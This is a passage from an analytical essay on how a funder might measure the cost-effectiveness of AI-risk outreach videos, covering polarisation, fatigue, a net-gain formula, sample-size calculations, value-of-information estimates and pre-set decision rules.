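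He is right that 24,000 words a week won't reach many voters. But his plan works only if the people who heard the alarm also get the explanation, and there is no particular reason to expect YouTube to show them both. He also treats brevity and exaggeration as the same thing, but a short message can be both alarming and true, such as "Some of the people building this technology think it could kill everyone."

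Some caveats take very little time. A 30-second statement that the AI 2027 scenario is a guess by a few forecasters, and that other experts dispute it, would take up 1.5% of the 34-minute video. It would have to come early, since viewers watched about ten minutes on average. The funder can make one version with the statement and one without, then compare how long people watch, how concerned they are and whether they can say how certain the forecast is. If few people stop watching because of the statement, she has no good reason to leave it out.

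### Partisan labels

Merve Hickok, president of the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that the money going to opposing AI camps has polarised the field. She says policymakers now either emphasise AI safety or resist it, as the Trump administration does, even though AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. RedState, a conservative outlet, described the other clients of Coxon's communications firm as "left-wing institutional money".

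Liberals' growing concern about extinction, which conservatives don't share, fits Hickok's account. But both sides still seem to agree on policy. Zvi quotes polling by David Shor that found large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even after hearing about the risk from China. Ben Cumming of FLI names Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders as supporters of a shared declaration on AI. Polarisation among politicians could still spread to voters, who often take their views from their party.

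Defenders of outreach can reply that silence would leave the industry unopposed. Huxiu reports that Leading the Future, the political network behind Build American AI, claims more than $140 million in donations and commitments, over 17 times the budget of FLI's advertising campaign. Those groups would be unlikely to stop spending if safety advocates went quiet. This is a good argument for some outreach, but it doesn't justify every additional piece. Only the polarisation that a video adds should count against it. A video attacking one party may add a lot, while one about the Hugging Face break-in may add almost none.

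A video about a political subject doesn't have to be partisan. 80,000 Hours found that some commenters thought its Grok video was too hard on Elon Musk and others thought it was too soft, but very few seemed angry. A funder can test for partisanship by showing a draft to supporters of both parties, then asking whether AI safety is a cause for people like them and whether they would support a particular law. If support for the law rises by four points among Democrats and falls by three among Republicans, the average change is slightly positive, but the video may have made the law harder to pass.

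Opponents also accuse advocates of encouraging violence. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a debate that Shapira announced in *Watch the Eliezer Yudkowsky vs. Secret AI Lab Director Debate*, an anonymous opponent warned Yudkowsky that his rhetoric could lead unstable people to harm AI researchers and their families. Yudkowsky answered that the chance of extinction was too high to stay silent about.

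A post about a book doesn't prove that the book caused an attack, and Lehane's employer has an interest in blaming its critics. But a message that reaches millions can do serious harm if it leads even one person to violence. The funder can't reliably estimate that risk, but she can refuse scripts that portray individual researchers as murderers and ask creators to reject violence explicitly.

### Fear without a remedy

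According to Fortune (2026), the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no specific evidence of negligence that anyone could correct. Fortune's writer wondered what to tell a friend who reports on the arts, since Coxon's main request was to other AI researchers. A frightened viewer who sees nothing they can do may stop watching such content. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who felt powerless over AI, might react that way.

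Frightening warnings could plausibly cause fatigue, but the evidence is mixed. Fear didn't stop readers in Johanna's experiment from wanting a pause in AI development. Each read only one article, though, so the experiment didn't test the effect of repeated warnings, which is where fatigue would come from.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* says the public moved on after the warnings of 2023. YouGov's numbers fell around that time, but people can lose interest because the news has stopped rather than because they are tired of it. Concern later recovered. After Coxon resigned, Shor found that the importance voters attach to AI had risen as much in a week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, and Zvi doubted that the full shift in opinion would remain after adjusting for how little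 many voters think about AI. The large reaction in one week is evidence against the idea that the public had already stopped listening, but it can't rule out fatigue after a year of similar warnings.

The funder can test for fatigue by randomly assigning people to watch one warning or four over a month, and giving half of each group a specific action to take. Afterwards, she offers everyone a choice between another AI risk video and videos on other subjects. If people who saw four warnings choose the AI video less often, repetition is putting them off, which viewer-minutes don't measure. If that drop disappears among people who were given an action to take, she should pay for a better call to action.

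### When more content makes the costs worse

Doubling a misleading video's reach roughly doubles the number of people it misleads, but it also increases the video's benefits. Net value becomes negative when the benefits diminish and the costs don't. The table assumes that the funder's video adds nothing for viewers who have already seen a similar one, while the risk of controversy stays at 10%.

| Viewers who have seen a similar video | People added | Expected loss to the field | Net gain |
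|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 75% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 90% | 800 | 2,000 | −1,200 |

The risk may also rise with the number of sponsored videos, because several with the same sponsor and argument can look like a campaign to a suspicious viewer. The similar messages from Plz Don't Kill Us showed that creators can give this impression without any instructions. If the chance of a controversy doubles to 20%, the video is already worth nothing when half of its viewers have seen a similar one.

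Producers have little reason to stop at that point, because most of the loss falls on others. Suppose one producer's channel is responsible for 5% of the million people whom outreach has made concerned about AI risk. If a controversy drives away 20,000 of them, only about 1,000 will be people the channel persuaded, so a 10% risk of controversy gives the channel an expected loss of 100. In the last row of the table, the producer expects to gain 800 people and lose 100, and so makes the video. The field as a whole has an expected net loss of 1,200 people.

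## Combining the estimates and testing them

The funder can now put her separate estimates into one formula:

net gain per dollar = (*N* × *d* × *v* − *H*) ÷ *C*

- *N* is the number of additional people reached. She multiplies unique reach by the share of those people who wouldn't otherwise have heard the argument.
- *d* is the lasting change per person, which is the immediate shift multiplied by the fraction of it that remains after 12 weeks.
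- *v* is the value of one such change, including whatever the person goes on to do about it.
- *H* is the expected harm, in the same units as the gain.
- *C* is the full cost, including unpaid work.

She has to measure the shift among people who are new to the argument, or she will discount twice for viewers who already know it.

### Two ways to spend $100,000

Suppose the funder is choosing between two projects. One is her 20-minute general explainer, which would mostly reach people who already watch videos about AI. The other is a series for American churchgoers in which pastors with online followings discuss the same risks.

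Every input in the table is an assumption, although several come from her earlier estimates. She counts one lasting change in a viewer of the explainer as 1, so *v* varies only for the series. There, *v* might be 0.5 if churchgoers are less likely to act, or 2 if their legislators have rarely heard from voters about AI.

| Assumed input | Explainer: low | Middle | High | Series: low | Middle | High |
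|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique reach | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Share new to the argument | 10% | 25% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Immediate shift, in points | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| Share of the shift left after 12 weeks | 12.5% | 50% | 60% | 12.5% | 50% | 60% |
| Value of each change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of a controversy that costs the field 20,000 people | 20% | 10% | 2% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
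| **Gain before harm** | 25 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 9 | 3,200 | 30,200 |
| **Net gain** | −4,000 | 0 | 17,600 | −4,000 | 1,200 | 29,800 |
| **Net gain per $1,000** | −40 | 0 | 176 | −40 | 12 | 298 |

With the middle values, the explainer reaches 400,000 people, but only 100,000 of them are new to the argument. It leaves 2,000 of these people concerned after 12 weeks, but the expected harm cancels that gain. The series reaches 200,000 people, 160,000 of whom are new to the argument. Its net gain is 1,200 people, at a cost of $83 per person.

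The results in the low and high columns are much less likely than they look. If each of the explainer's five uncertain inputs has a 1 in 10 chance of being as bad as its low value, and the inputs are independent, the chance that all five are that bad is 1 in 100,000. A spreadsheet that draws each input at random a few thousand times gives a more realistic range.

The middle column should contain averages rather than the most likely values, to allow for the occasional hit. For a creator without a strong record, 400,000 people is already optimistic.

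### Which inputs decide the ranking

To find out what the choice depends on, the funder changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their middle values.

| Input | Middle value | The explainer wins if it is | Is that within the assumed range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer's reach | 400,000 | above 640,000 | Yes |
| Explainer's share of new viewers | 25% | above 40% | Yes |
| Explainer's immediate shift | 4 points | above 6.4 points | No |
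| Series' reach | 200,000 | below 125,000 | Yes |
| Series' share of new viewers | 80% | below 50% | No |
| Series' immediate shift | 4 points | below 2.5 points | Yes |
| Value of a change in a churchgoer | 1 | below 0.63 | Yes |
| Series' chance of a controversy | 10% | above 16% | Yes |

The series is ahead, but not by much. The table leaves out how quickly the effect fades because that probably affects both projects about equally and so doesn't change which is better. Fading still matters when deciding whether either is worth funding. If only 31% of the shift remains after 12 weeks, the series just breaks even.

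Some of these inputs are cheap to check. The pastors can show her their viewing statistics for free, and a short survey of their followers would show how many have heard the argument. Measuring the immediate shift takes an experiment. She can't test how much a concerned churchgoer is worth compared with a concerned technology enthusiast, so she has to decide that herself and write it down.

### Tests and the samples they need

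Percy, commenting on the QAVM study, argued that its title should have asked about cost per view instead of cost-effectiveness, because YouTube has no data on what viewers learn. A survey experiment can supply the missing data if it has enough participants:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the control and treatment groups that hold the view. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a shift from 50% to 52%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4996 ÷ 0.0004, or about 9,800 people in each group. Assuming each participant costs $5, the test costs $98,000 and leaves $2,000 for the video.

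Halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Detecting a shift of 4 points takes about 2,400 people per group, which the funder could just about afford. But if half of that shift fades within 12 weeks, she needs 9,800 people per group to detect the remaining 2 points. If only 60% of participants answer the follow-up, she has to start with more than 16,000 per group.

She can reduce the sample she needs by asking both groups the main question before the video as well as after it. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first cuts the necessary sample by about half. Detecting a change of a given size also takes fewer people when the view is rare. For example, detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 people per group.

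Even a small test can refute a large claim. With 450 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points. If a creator promises a 15-point shift and the test finds 3, the promise is almost certainly wrong, although the true effect could still be anywhere from about -3.5 to 9.5 points.

**Randomised invitations** measure the effect on people who choose to watch. An organisation invites a random half of its mailing list to watch the video, then compares everyone it invited with everyone it didn't. Suppose 20% of the invited group and 2% of the others watch, and average concern ends up 0.72 points higher in the invited group. The effect on those who watched because of the invitation is then 0.72 ÷ (0.20 − 0.02), or 4 points.

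Detecting a difference of 0.72 points takes about 76,000 people per group. ControlAI's mailing list is large enough, but surveying that many people would be very expensive. Invitations therefore work best for outcomes that an organisation can count for free, such as messages to legislators.

**Regional holdouts** suit advertising because advertisers can choose where their ads run. The funder pairs similar cities, flips a coin to decide which city in each pair gets the ads, and compares sign-ups or survey answers. People in the same city share local news and often resemble each other, so each additional respondent there adds less information. To adjust for this, she divides the total sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of respondents per city and *ρ* is the correlation between their answers.

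If *ρ* is 0.01, then 4,000 respondents spread over 40 cities give about as much precision as 2,000 independent ones. Surveying ten times as many people in the same 40 cities raises that only to about 3,600, so she should add cities before she adds respondents per city.

A funder can compare a training programme's fellows who only just got in with applicants who only just missed out, but only if the programme scores all its applicants before it decides and keeps the scores. The result is little evidence about the programme's best fellows. But the funder most needs to know about people near the cut-off, because if she pays for one more place, it will probably go to one of them.

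### How much to spend on measurement

A test is worth paying for when its result could change a later decision. Suppose the funder expects to give another $400,000 for similar work next year. Her estimate that the series shifts opinion by 4 points could be the average of two possibilities, a 60% chance that it shifts opinion by 6.25 points and a 40% chance that it shifts opinion by only 0.625 points. Each $100,000 would produce a net gain of 3,000 people in the first case and a net loss of 1,500 in the second.

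Without a test, she would spend the $400,000 on the series and expect to gain 4 × 1,200 = 4,800 people. If she knew in advance whether the series would work well, she would fund it only if it would, and would expect to gain 0.6 × 4 × 3,000 = 7,200. Perfect information would therefore add an expected 2,400 people. This assumes that she would otherwise fund another general explainer, with a net gain of zero.

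A real test with 450 people in each group picks the right possibility about 80% of the time. She then funds a good series with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Her expected gain is 4 × (0.48 × 3,000 − 0.08 × 1,500) = 5,280 people, or 480 more than without a test. The test costs $4,500, which would have gained 54 people if she had spent it on the series.

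| People per group | Cost at $5 each | Chance of picking the right possibility | People gained through better later grants | People given up to pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $2,000 | 71% | 0 | 24 |
| 450 | $4,500 | 80% | 480 | 54 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 90% | 1,440 | 120 |
| 2,000 | $20,000 | 96% | 2,020 | 240 |

The smallest test is worth nothing because the funder would pay for the series whatever the result. Even after a bad result, she would expect the series to do slightly more good than harm. Funders who want to show that they are measuring results can easily buy a test like this.

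The test with 450 people is more useful than its statistical power suggests. It can't reliably detect a shift smaller than about 9 points, but she needs only a better guess about which of two possibilities is true. She will also be unsure about reach and fading, which this test doesn't measure, so her chance of making the right decision is lower than the table shows.

If she had only $25,000 to give later, none of these tests would pay for itself. But she can publish the result, which may change other funders' grants. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, Coefficient Giving's grants for building the field's capacity, which include media projects, average around $300,000.

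Future budgets may also be much larger. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. If even a small part of that goes to public communication, finding out now what works is worth far more than in this example.

### Comparing outreach with policy work and research

The series may do better than the explainer and still be a poor use of $100,000. Abramovitch eventually wants to compare videos with policy work, research and training in common units, as health charities do with years of healthy life. Abramovitch and Austin point to a survey by the blogger Scott Alexander as an example of such units.

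For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024), Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, how they would trade one kind of output for another. He received 61 responses and kept 50, mostly dropping people who had failed a comprehension question. His base unit was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. The median respondent valued that researcher as much as giving a good grantmaker an extra $125,000.

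Respondents valued a typical AI journalist as much as about 1.2 technical researchers or 1.7 policy specialists. They considered 32.5 "good video explainers" equal to $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, 13 academics working on technical AI safety, or a 5-percentage-point improvement in American AI policy. Alexander defined that improvement as moving the expected policy from the 50th percentile of good outcomes to the 55th.

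By these figures, one good video explainer is worth about $250,000, or as much as two researchers. If "explainer" means a single video, a $100,000 grant breaks even with a 40% chance of producing a good one. If it means a person who makes such videos for years, a $25,000 place in a training programme breaks even when it raises a fellow's chance of becoming such a person by 10 percentage points.

Training researchers looks even better on the same exchange rates. A commenter estimated that adding one person to a MATS cohort costs $20,000 to $25,000, so $100,000 would pay for four or five places. If each person became a researcher of average value, the funder's $100,000 would have to produce at least two good explainers to match them if spent on communication.

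But Alexander asked about the average graduate, and someone who gets in only because the cohort has grown may be less promising. A commenter involved in running MATS replied that mentors choose by different criteria and rarely compete for the same people, and that mentors considered the largest cohort up to then the most skilled. Another commenter pointed out that most participants had already spent dozens or hundreds of hours on existing material and community events that someone had to pay for. Some of that material was presumably videos, so outreach deserves part of the credit for those researchers.

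The survey has other weaknesses. One commenter called its results "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy", given how much power the American government has over AI companies. Another found that support for different kinds of outreach tended to go together, as did support for policy work and for technical work. The medians therefore partly reflect how many supporters of each happened to answer. Alexander recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point, and funding for the field has grown a lot since.

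The funder doesn't need to accept anyone else's exchange rates. She can work out what trade each choice implies and ask herself whether she would make it:

| Instead of the series' 1,200 people, $100,000 could buy | So the series is better only if |
|---|---|
| About 20 signatures from British lawmakers, at ControlAI's past pace | 60 lastingly concerned people are worth more than one signature |
| Four or five places at MATS | 240 to 300 lastingly concerned people are worth more than one extra researcher |

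Both rows assume that none of these signatures or researchers would have come without her money, and that additional ones would cost no more than these did.

### What funders have published about their criteria

Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers books, podcasts, newsletters and videos. It invites projects that explore new topics, go deeper into thinly covered ones, bring familiar subjects to new audiences, or make those subjects more accessible. The pastors' series clearly fits. The general explainer could qualify as "more accessible", but nearly any applicant can claim that.

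One of its hypothetical examples is a documentary series that presents thoughtful cases for and against the idea that powerful AI might secretly work against its makers. This suggests that an applicant shouldn't expect a high score for persuasion alone.

The series also fits the Future of Life Institute's preference for creators who can reach new audiences. Neither funder publishes a minimum number of people reached or persuaded per dollar, so an applicant can't tell from the criteria whether 12 people per $1,000 is enough.

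The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* has the clearest statement about marginal value. The fund says it looks at how a project would use additional money, not only at how cost-effective its existing work is, because successful projects often struggle to use further funding as effectively. It also considers track records, but is open to people who are new to AI safety if other signs suggest they could do great work.

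Smaller projects lost one source of money in 2026, when the Long-Term Future Fund closed after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Some of its managers planned to continue part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, according to *Closing the LTFF, spending down funds, and a new AI fund*. EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which usually gives less than $150,000 and expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing while a few do very well.

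The size would suit either of the funder's projects. But the new fund mainly supports technical safety and governance, so persuading it to fund a series for churchgoers might be hard. It promises quarterly reports on what it funded and why, which would let outsiders compare its forecasts with the results.

When Coefficient Giving closed its call for AI governance proposals in January 2026, it announced in its *Request for Proposals* that more of its staff would work on finding and filling potentially critical gaps. So if a promising project still has no money, the funder should ask whether larger funders have missed it or turned it down.

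### Rules to set before the results arrive

Funders can easily find reasons to continue after a disappointing result. They might say that the video raised awareness, that the sample was too small, or that the next video will be better. It is harder to justify continuing this way if they wrote down beforehand what they would do after each possible result.

She first has to choose the outcome. In a comment on the 80,000 Hours retrospective, someone from the charity evaluator ACE asked what 80,000 Hours was evaluating its videos for. The commenter noted that animal advocates also have many documentaries but still lack clear evidence that these are a cost-effective way to help animals.

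Suppose the funder chooses concern about losing control of AI. She pays $15,000 for a pilot episode, spends $20,000 on testing it with 2,000 people in each group, and holds back the remaining $65,000. She then writes down these rules:

| Immediate shift in the test | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5 points | Stop, and spend the $65,000 on something else |
| 2.5 to 5 points | Finish the series, but make no further grants until its reach is known |
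| Above 5 points | Finish the series, and offer half of next year's $400,000 if it reaches at least 125,000 people |

The formula gives 2.5 points as the shift at which the series' gain equals its expected harm, with the other inputs at their middle values. If the series' true effect is 4 points, the test will still come out below 2.5 about 17% of the time, and she will stop a good project by mistake. The bar for expansion is higher because expanding a bad project would be a worse mistake. A series with a true effect of 0.625 points has less than a 1% chance of meeting that bar.

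She pays the other half of the $400,000 only if follow-ups after 12 weeks show that more than 1.25 points remain. One follow-up will be too small to determine this, so she plans from the start to combine the results from several series.

The rules should also set when she looks at the data. If she checks a test five times while it is running and stops as soon as the result looks significant, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. If she wants to check early, she needs a stricter standard for significance at each check.

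Finally, she needs a rule for news that makes the test out of date. If another incident like the Hugging Face break-in happens between the test and the release, her comparison of the two groups will still be valid for the week she made it, but many churchgoers may have heard the argument by the time the series comes out. She could agree in advance to repeat the survey of the pastors' followers after any such incident, and to stop if fewer than half of them are still new to the argument, because the series would then be no better than the explainer, which she had already judged to be worth nothing.
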